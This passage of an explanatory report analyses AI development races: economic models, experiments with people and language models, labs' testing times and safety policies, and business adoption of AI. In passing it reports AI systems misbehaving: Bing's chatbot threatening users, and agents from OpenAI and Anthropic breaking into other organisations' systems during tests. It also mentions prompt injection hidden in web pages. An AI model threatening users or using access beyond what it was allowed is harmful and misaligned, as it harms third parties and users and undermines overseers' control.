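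When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. A simple example, which is not from the paper, may explain why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and it earns nothing if it loses. If a firm with one equal rival becomes 10 percent faster, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, an improvement of about 5 percent. With four equal rivals, its chance rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, an improvement of about 8 percent. If the extra speed also makes success 6 percent less likely when the firm does win, going faster lowers its expected payoff against one rival but raises it against four.

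Firms may race for AGI even when they expect it to make them worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

In another invented example, two firms can build AGI, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Success is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe costs each firm $200 billion. On average the winner loses $20 billion, because a 60 percent chance of gaining $100 billion is worth $60 billion, while a 40 percent chance of losing $200 billion costs $80 billion. A firm with no rivals would therefore not build AGI.

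A firm whose rival is already building AGI doesn't have that choice. If it stays out, the rival wins and the firm's expected loss is $80 billion. If it joins with an even chance of winning, its expected loss is $50 billion, halfway between the winner's $20 billion and the loser's $80 billion. Joining therefore reduces its expected loss by $30 billion. The rival can make the same calculation, so both firms race and each expects to lose $50 billion, although neither would lose anything if both stayed out.

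The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to this decision if joining leaves the risk unchanged. If the catastrophe cost each firm $400 billion, joining would still be worth $30 billion, because the firm would face the same possible loss whether or not it joined. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the same effect in a model of when to deploy AGI. The loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the comparison, so a larger loss deters no one. The size of the loss does matter if joining raises the risk. In the example, joining is no longer worthwhile if it raises the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 52 percent, or to 47 percent when the loss is $400 billion. A firm that knows its haste adds to the danger therefore has some reason to hold back, and more reason when the possible loss is larger.

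Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that builds it until the number of firms passes a critical threshold. Beyond that, the expected value is negative, but firms still race to build it. Giving firms more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. Below the threshold, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety, but above the threshold it increases the risk.

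The model may also explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. A firm that would rather not race, but would lose more by dropping out alone, benefits from a rule that slows everyone, so its call for regulation could be both sincere and self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support such rules because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety.

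### Splitting the pressure to hurry into its parts

A lab may hurry because it wants the prize, because it ignores the risk it imposes on others, or because it wants its money sooner. Gan tries to measure these causes separately. Gan's scenario covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for research on stronger models, while the share for safety stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business, and one of them also wins the prize, which makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

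Waiting helps in this scenario because labs learn about safety over time. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the hazard of all later models to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Waiting also adds risk, because dangerous models stay in use for longer at each level of capability, but the benefit is larger in Gan's baseline.

A lab that considers waiting one more month has two costs to weigh. It will get its money a month later, which costs 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, which costs it 2.5 percent of what it can expect to earn. In return the hazard falls, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. The month therefore has to remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will take it. (A reduction of 1 percent here means 0.01 off the total hazard, added up over the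 whole period.) Gan's general formula for the reduction that a racing lab requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The last quantity, κ, measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds.

If the three labs decided together, they would count the whole reduction in hazard and ignore the contest for the prize, since one of them would win it in any case. Their only loss from a month of delay would be the 0.25 percent for discounting, so they would accept any month that reduced the hazard by more than that. Racing labs require a reduction 8 percentage points larger. Ignoring the risk to rivals (the hazard externality) accounts for 0.5 of those points, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

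The next table shows what happens to the three labs when Gan removes one or both of these forces. The 37 months in the third row come from putting Gan's research share into the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work besides discounting | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
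| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row would nearly stop research, and it is hard to imagine an industry agreeing to that. Research's share of computing power has to fall so far because computing power keeps growing. Cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year. It takes 30 months and leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

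The contest's share of the difference between 75 and 6 percent depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the difference. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the risk will give up three times as much safety for the same gain in its odds of winning, so removing either force also weakens the other.

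The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it before the hazard externality and 20 percent when Gan removes it after. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. The gap also shrinks, from 69 points to 21.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not from a measurement. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest, κ, high enough to make them do so, rather than observing it. The 7.5 percent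 is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained. It shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced that fast despite that much danger.

Some of the results hold up well when the assumptions change. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months rather than 18, a common rule still reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, however, no value of κ makes the labs settle on half their computing power, so the original calculation is impossible.

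### More competitors

The models give fairly similar results for the effect of adding more companies. The table compares three of them. For Armstrong and colleagues, it shows the average risk of disaster when enmity and maximum capability are both 1. For Han and colleagues, it shows the highest risk at which carelessness spreads when careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. The last column shows the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model with the baseline figures.

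| Number of competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 78% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 94% | 81% |

More competitors increase the danger for a different reason in each model. In the first, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best team and the second best, and the leader takes less care when that gap is small. In the second, a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent while the upper one rises, so developers harm themselves by hurrying over a wider range. In Gan's model, each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the risk.

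Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception in which adding teams lowers the risk, but only where the risk is already small. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks and strong ones feel safe enough to be careful. In a large field, the winner is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. With a maximum capability of 1, it raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

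Gan's figures in the table also depend on dividing a given amount of danger among however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs beyond the third may each do slightly less research, because they no longer ignore a growing share of the hazard they cause. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so their result is more relevant to a merger or a break-up than to the arrival of a new company with its own money and chips.

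### If safety cost no speed, or speed won no prize

All four models assume that safety slows a company down and that arriving sooner improves its chance of the prize. The first assumption is only partly true. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many types of accident. For example, an agent that deletes fewer files by mistake is both safer and easier to sell. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, which customers don't encounter in daily use. The article claims that frontier companies neglect the research needed to prevent such catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

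A race can also weaken safety work in ways that a larger safety budget does not fix. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a faster race leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. Much safety research also consists of evaluating risks, and an evaluation does little good if the developer will go ahead regardless of the results.

The models differ in how much it would help if safety slowed developers less. If safety took half as much speed from the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader could adopt twice as much of it without falling behind. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent. In Han and colleagues' model, a small loss of speed does almost as much damage as a large one. If careless developers are only 1 percent faster, carelessness still spreads at every risk up to 67 percent, because the winner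 takes the whole final prize however narrow the victory. Developers would lose their reason to be careless only if it made them no faster.

In Gan's model, the trade-off depends on how much labs learn about safety by waiting. If they learned nothing, each extra month of delay would only add exposure to dangerous models. Labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, and all of the danger would remain.

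The second assumption, that speed wins the prize, holds less well in markets where followers do nearly as well as leaders. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. The promise works by making winning less valuable compared with losing. If the winner gives away half, and every company values the donations as highly as its own profits, enmity falls by half. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 can then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If companies value the donations only 60 percent as highly, it can maintain 0.32.

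Customers who readily switched to the next good model could have the same effect without any promise. Halving κ in Gan's model cuts the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it makes labs put all their computing power into research except the 5 percent for safety, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Nobody has measured κ for the AI market. The frequent changes of leader up to 2026 suggest that a head start matters fairly little, but companies that expect some future lead to be permanent will act as if it mattered a great deal.

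Han and colleagues also examined races in which the final prize is so distant that revenue along the way matters more. Speed then has little influence on the outcome, and careful developers usually win. The main restraint on careless developers is the chance of being found out and losing that round's revenue. When risk is low, developers are more careful than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues say regulators should encourage them to take more chances.

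Removing the prize does not always slow labs down, however. Gan finds that labs would devote at least half their computing power to research even without a contest if full-speed development carried a risk of catastrophe below about 12 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk of catastrophe, although the respondents were not asked about a race at full speed. Labs that estimate the risk to be that low would hurry to earn money sooner, and each would still ignore the share of the risk that falls on its rivals.

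## What people and companies do when rivals are close

The models of a race assume that companies calculate correctly or copy whoever earned the most. Real people and companies may do neither. Researchers have watched people, and later language models, play an AI race for small prizes. Evidence about companies comes from their launches, safety reports and written policies.

### People in an AI race

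Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

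Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose safe development, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. At the end, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

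The table shows what the rules imply for a player who makes the same choice in all nine rounds.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Expected points, maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe, unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, players do best when both are careful, but a careful player who meets a careless one gets almost nothing. Mistrust can therefore make both careless, as it does in the model by Han and colleagues.

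Players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, so even a heavy penalty for constant unsafe play did little to discourage a single unsafe round. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice brings a risk of only 10 percent, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

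This may be why the maximum risk mattered so little. After the first round, participants chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their taste for risky gambles would affect how often they chose unsafe, but neither prediction held. The difference at 10 percent was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be due to the risk level at all. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum.

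The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a player had an even chance of choosing unsafe after the rival made a safe move, that chance rose to 65 to 70 percent after an unsafe move, depending on the analysis. Some of this increase may reflect lasting differences between pairs, since two people who both like to hurry will seem to copy each other. The analysis that the researchers planned in advance, which accounts for such differences, puts the chance at about 57 percent, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

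The experiment's best-known finding, which is also in the paper's title, is that people take more risks when they fall behind. After a round in which both players chose safe, a player one step behind had about a 57 percent chance of choosing unsafe, compared with 50 percent for a level player. The effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also depends on the player's previous choice. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they call the results exploratory. The evidence that people match their rivals is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they take more risks when they fall behind.

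The experiment has two larger gaps as a guide to how companies behave. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt rivals and the public. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payoff for unsafe choices.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

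People differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games appeared in all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with a safe first round. Even a model whose average was close to the human average could play quite differently from a typical person.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the level of risk. It chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. That is closer to a calculated answer than anything people did, though a model can make a sensible-looking choice without a sound calculation.

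When the researchers told a model that it was playing an executive with a strong taste for risk, instead of a very cautious one, its rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' own taste for risk, measured with gambles before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison might do better or worse, and until someone tests them, their play is weak evidence about strategy and no evidence about how AI companies behave. The spread from 17 to 83 percent does show that the rules of a race do not alone determine how careful a player will be, so companies in the same race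 may also differ in how careful they are.

### Launches and testing time

A clear early case of companies rushing to catch up with a rival came in the winter of 2022–23. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not made it generally available. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Bard's promotional material contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot sent threats to some users and declarations of love to others. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions ten days after the chatbot's launch.

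Google had held back its own technology before ChatGPT and changed its mind within ten weeks of ChatGPT's success, so competition is by far the most likely reason for the timing. The case that haste caused the faults is weaker, because chatbots tested for much longer also invented facts. The fall in Alphabet's shares probably reflected investors' fear of competition from Microsoft as well as the chatbot's mistake about a telescope.

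In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous capabilities. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers got six months for GPT-4, while some now had less than a week. One current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources believed OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and identifies the model in question as o3.

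Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same newspaper report. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, provided some separate support. It said it had "relatively little time" with o3 and more time with an earlier flagship, o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. Former employees also complained, according to Outsource Accelerator, that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. Even a long test might therefore have missed a fault introduced by the last changes.

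OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report, gave a more specific defence. It said OpenAI could now improve models more often and with less training than before, so the company needed "scalable evaluations" that could keep up, with periodic deeper checks to confirm that the quick ones worked.

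That defence is partly reasonable. An automated test that runs overnight can replace weeks of manual work, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. Six months and a few days may also measure different things, if the first covers all the work on GPT-4 before release and the second covers only the time that some testers had. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for. Outside testers, who were among those who complained, need time to find problems that nobody expected.

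### Late and missing safety reports

A *system card* or *model card* is a report in which a lab describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the risks it found. Outsiders can use it to judge a release, but only if it appears on time, and in 2025 several were late or missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

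These cases are easier to verify than testing times, because anyone can compare the two dates. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a lab may test a model thoroughly and write up the results late, or publish a long report on hasty tests. The labels also give a company some freedom to decide when its duty to report begins. A great many people could already use the model labeled "experimental", and OpenAI was selling the one labeled "not a frontier model" to software developers. A company under pressure to launch will find it easier to delay a report than a product, because customers are waiting only for the product.

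### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for it even during development, and says it will halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

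When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and assess that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism.

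The exception makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If a rival's unguarded model already helps people plan cyberattacks, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model protects few people and drives customers away. This reasoning doesn't hold for a system that might act against its developer's wishes, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own chance of an accident, however badly the first one behaves. OpenAI's leaders would also decide whether their own company qualifies for the exception. An internal safety group advises them and a board committee oversees them, but no outsider has to agree.

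Anthropic's exception is broader. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

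Anthropic's clause can apply even when every rival is careful, as long as one of them is close, whereas OpenAI's applies only after a rival has done something careless. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, and Anthropic's policy is very similar. Still, the policy does not forbid a pause, and Anthropic delayed a stage of training in November 2026.

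Both policies resemble what people did in the experiment, where players tended to answer an unsafe move with another. The prospect of a matching response could keep everyone careful, because a company gains less from dropping its safeguards if it expects rivals to follow. But matching can also let one careless release lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, provided that it follows them when it is losing customers. OpenAI may also change the conditions. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the EU's AI Act, that it will continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

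### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI systems early and gradually makes them safer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has often defended this strategy as a way to "acclimate" society, Tan (2025) notes in *The Suicide Region*. Testers in a laboratory cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try. Faults found while models are still fairly weak do less damage, and developers can fix them before the next model. Schools, courts and security teams may also find it easier to adapt to several small changes than to one large one. A lab that worked in secret for years would lose these benefits and might release a system nobody was ready for.

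OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in stages. OpenAI says it tested the agent before offering it to Pro subscribers in February 2025. It trained the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. It then spent more time testing the agent, using both people and automated methods, before giving more customers access.

But a lab can release a model gradually without releasing it early. The deep research case supports starting with a few customers and adding more as testing continues, which a lab could still do if it began two months later. The benefits also shrink if a lab launches its next model before users have found the faults in the current one, because it then learns about them too late. Some faults are hard to undo. A developer can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but it cannot restore files that an agent has deleted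 from a customer's computer or recall an open-weight model.

An early release also affects rivals. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, and the public learned a great deal from it about what such systems could do, as did Google and Microsoft. The release may have given society more time to adapt, but other companies then sped up, which may have reduced that time.

Companies have also held models back, though close rivals make this more expensive. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, when it had no AI product to sell. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly, it said, to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. Anthropic started late as a result, though it later caught up. In 2026, with far more revenue at stake,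 Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whether smaller disasters slow a race

Tan argues that a *warning shot*, a serious but limited disaster such as an AI system cutting off power to hospitals, would probably not slow the race much, though some people expect it to make AI companies and governments more careful. The argument, which also appears in the paper's 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes from *real options* theory, which places a value on the freedom to invest later. Normally, the more an investor could lose by a mistake, the more reason there is to wait. But waiting gives no protection in a race where one competitor's mistake harms everyone.

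Suppose that two competitors can each deploy a powerful AI system for $20 billion, and that the system has an 80 percent chance of working safely. The first to deploy wins the whole prize, but a catastrophe would cost each of them $200 billion. In Tan's model, going first is better than following once the prize is worth more than $25 billion, because an 80 percent chance of $25 billion covers the $20 billion cost. The risk of catastrophe doesn't affect this choice, since both competitors bear it whoever goes first. But once that risk is counted, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than $75 billion. Between those two figures, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both competitors race to deploy a system that they expect to lose money on.

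Suppose a smaller disaster convinces both competitors that a catastrophe would cost $400 billion each. The prize needed for a positive expected value rises to $125 billion, but the threshold for racing stays at $25 billion, so they still race, with worse prospects. A competitor that considers itself safer than its rival may even speed up. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 75 percent chance of working safely, its threshold falls from $12.5 billion before the disaster to zero afterward, because the higher cost of a catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to stop the rival from going first.

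Tan allows for an exception, in which a warning shot slows the race by leading governments to make the leader pay for damage or share its prize. The model's arithmetic implies another, because people learn from an accident how likely failure is, as well as how much damage it could do. If the disaster cut both competitors' estimate of the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold for going first would double to $50 billion. Tan also assumes that the competitors are states and that the loser gets nothing. If a follower could expect 30 percent of the prize, the original threshold would rise from $25 billion to $62.5 billion.

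The 2026 revision of the paper also discusses a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two competitors can both choose restraint, and have no reason to abandon it, if a catastrophe would hurt them more than going first would help them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* replies that this model describes competitors who have not yet started, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes that the other will continue. If that is right, a warning shot would help most if it came early.

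The events of 2026 only partly support Tan. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, METR reported in August. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training and shelved a model, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model, so a limited accident can slow companies down for a while. But the race continued, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models in November.

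This was also a weak test. The break-in did far less damage than the disasters Tan has in mind, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since its agents had caused the trouble and could cause more. A better test would be whether a company slows down after a rival's accident when nobody blames that company for anything. Anthropic's delay does not quite qualify, because some of its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

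### Whether competition caused these decisions

Most of this record fits the theory that close rivals make companies less careful, but it also fits other explanations. OpenAI's testing times may have fallen because its tests improved, because new models came out more often, or because safety work was underfunded. A monopoly with impatient investors might also cut testing. Google's model card could have been late because of poor organisation. Only the launches of early 2023 follow a rival's move so closely that it is hard to doubt competition was a cause, and they are better evidence about when companies released their chatbots than about how they tested them.

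The cases that become public are a biased sample. Employees who think testing is too short have more reason to talk to a newspaper than those who think it is adequate. A company may postpone a launch by a month without anyone outside learning of it, or publicize a delay because it wants a reputation for care. Counting the known cases of rushed and delayed launches therefore doesn't show how common either is.

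The labs' internal release calendars would help more. For each model, a researcher would need the planned launch date, the planned tests, and a dated record of every change to either. Rivals' surprise releases could then serve as a natural experiment. If a lab cut a model's planned testing from eight weeks to five in the days after an unexpected launch, while a model for a different market kept its eight weeks, competition would be a much more convincing explanation. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern across many launches and several labs would be hard to explain any other way.

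Days of testing are a poor measure on their own, since one day of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones. The researcher would also need to know how many hours testers worked, how much computing power they used, how many serious faults they found, and how many other serious faults users found after release. If testing times fell and users found no more faults than before, OpenAI's defence would look good.

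Laboratory experiments could answer part of the question much sooner. One could repeat the AI race with some participants playing alone for a fixed reward and others playing against a rival, with everything else the same. Another could vary how much the loser receives, which would test the race models' main prediction that people cut fewer corners when coming second pays nearly as well as coming first.

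## Why a working system must also be trusted before it earns money

A lab that releases a system first still has to persuade customers to rely on it. A firm that buys an agent usually pays for the agent's mistakes, so it tends to limit the agent to work where mistakes cost little or are easy to catch. This gives the lab a commercial reason to test its system despite the pressure to hurry. That reason is weaker when buyers struggle to tell a careful lab from a careless one, and a valuable lead can outweigh it.

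### What a mistake costs the buyer

Suppose a clerk can process an invoice for $5 without mistakes, and an agent can do it for $0.50 but gets 2 percent of invoices wrong. If a wrong invoice costs $20 to fix, mistakes add an average of $0.40 per invoice, and the firm still saves $4.10 per invoice by using the agent. If a wrong invoice costs $1,000, mistakes add an average of $20, and the firm should keep the clerk. It could also have the agent do the work and pay the clerk $3 per invoice to check it, which would save $1.50 per invoice if the clerk catches every mistake.

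These sums also limit what the lab can charge. The firm would pay up to $4.60 an invoice for the agent where mistakes are cheap, up to $2 where a clerk has to check the work, and nothing where mistakes are expensive and nobody checks. If the lab cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the firm could drop the checks even if each mistake cost $1,000, and would pay up to $3 an invoice.

But the firm has to know that the error rate has fallen. If the firm thinks that error rates of 0.2 percent and 4 percent are equally likely, it expects mistakes to cost $21 an invoice, so it keeps the clerk and won't pay more than $2 an invoice for the agent. The agent is trustworthy enough to work alone, but the lab loses up to $1 an invoice because the firm can't tell this.

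Long tasks make this harder because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82 percent of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why AI can't be trusted for mission-critical work yet*, argued that models were already capable enough, but had not done more for the economy because nobody could control them with near certainty. He held that even a 1 percent chance of a model going wrong rules it out for critical tasks. That standard is about right for tasks where a single failure would be ruinous and nobody could catch it in time, but it is too strict as a general rule. Where mistakes cost little, a 1 percent error rate would add only $0.20 to the cost of an invoice, and firms already rely on people who go wrong more often than that.

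### How much work firms give to AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from under a fifth to more than two-thirds. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives one of the lowest estimates. The bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8 percent of firms said yes, as did 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees and around 14 percent of those in retail.

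Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys. The Census figure for late 2025 shows that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI. In the other two surveys, about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, and senior leaders' answers implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, roughly 70 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia have adopted it. Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts. The Census figure counts a five-person shop and a bank equally, whereas a labour-force figure includes everyone at the bank even if only one department uses AI.

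A lab's revenue depends more on how much work a firm hands over to AI than on whether the firm uses it at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers that about 117,000 American businesses gave the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10 percent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three business functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common function, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85 percent reported using it for writing or editing, 50 percent for finding information or technical help, and 47 percent for analysing documents. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the state's Department of Commerce, found that only about 10 percent of the firms that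 used AI had replaced an employee's task with it, and most of those had replaced only a few tasks.

This is what we would expect from the invoice example, since an employee can read a draft before sending it. But writing is also what language models do best, so the pattern doesn't prove that the cost of mistakes keeps firms from going further.

Larger companies are using agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey conducted in May and June, with 1,719 respondents. The survey defined an agent as a system that plans and carries out several stages of a task on its own. Among respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed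 at 22 percent.

Few companies have scaled agents in any one kind of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 percent of respondents to the McKinsey survey reported scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. Only 37 percent credited AI with any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Over a third of respondents worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the survey describes big business far better than the average firm.

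### Why firms do not use it more

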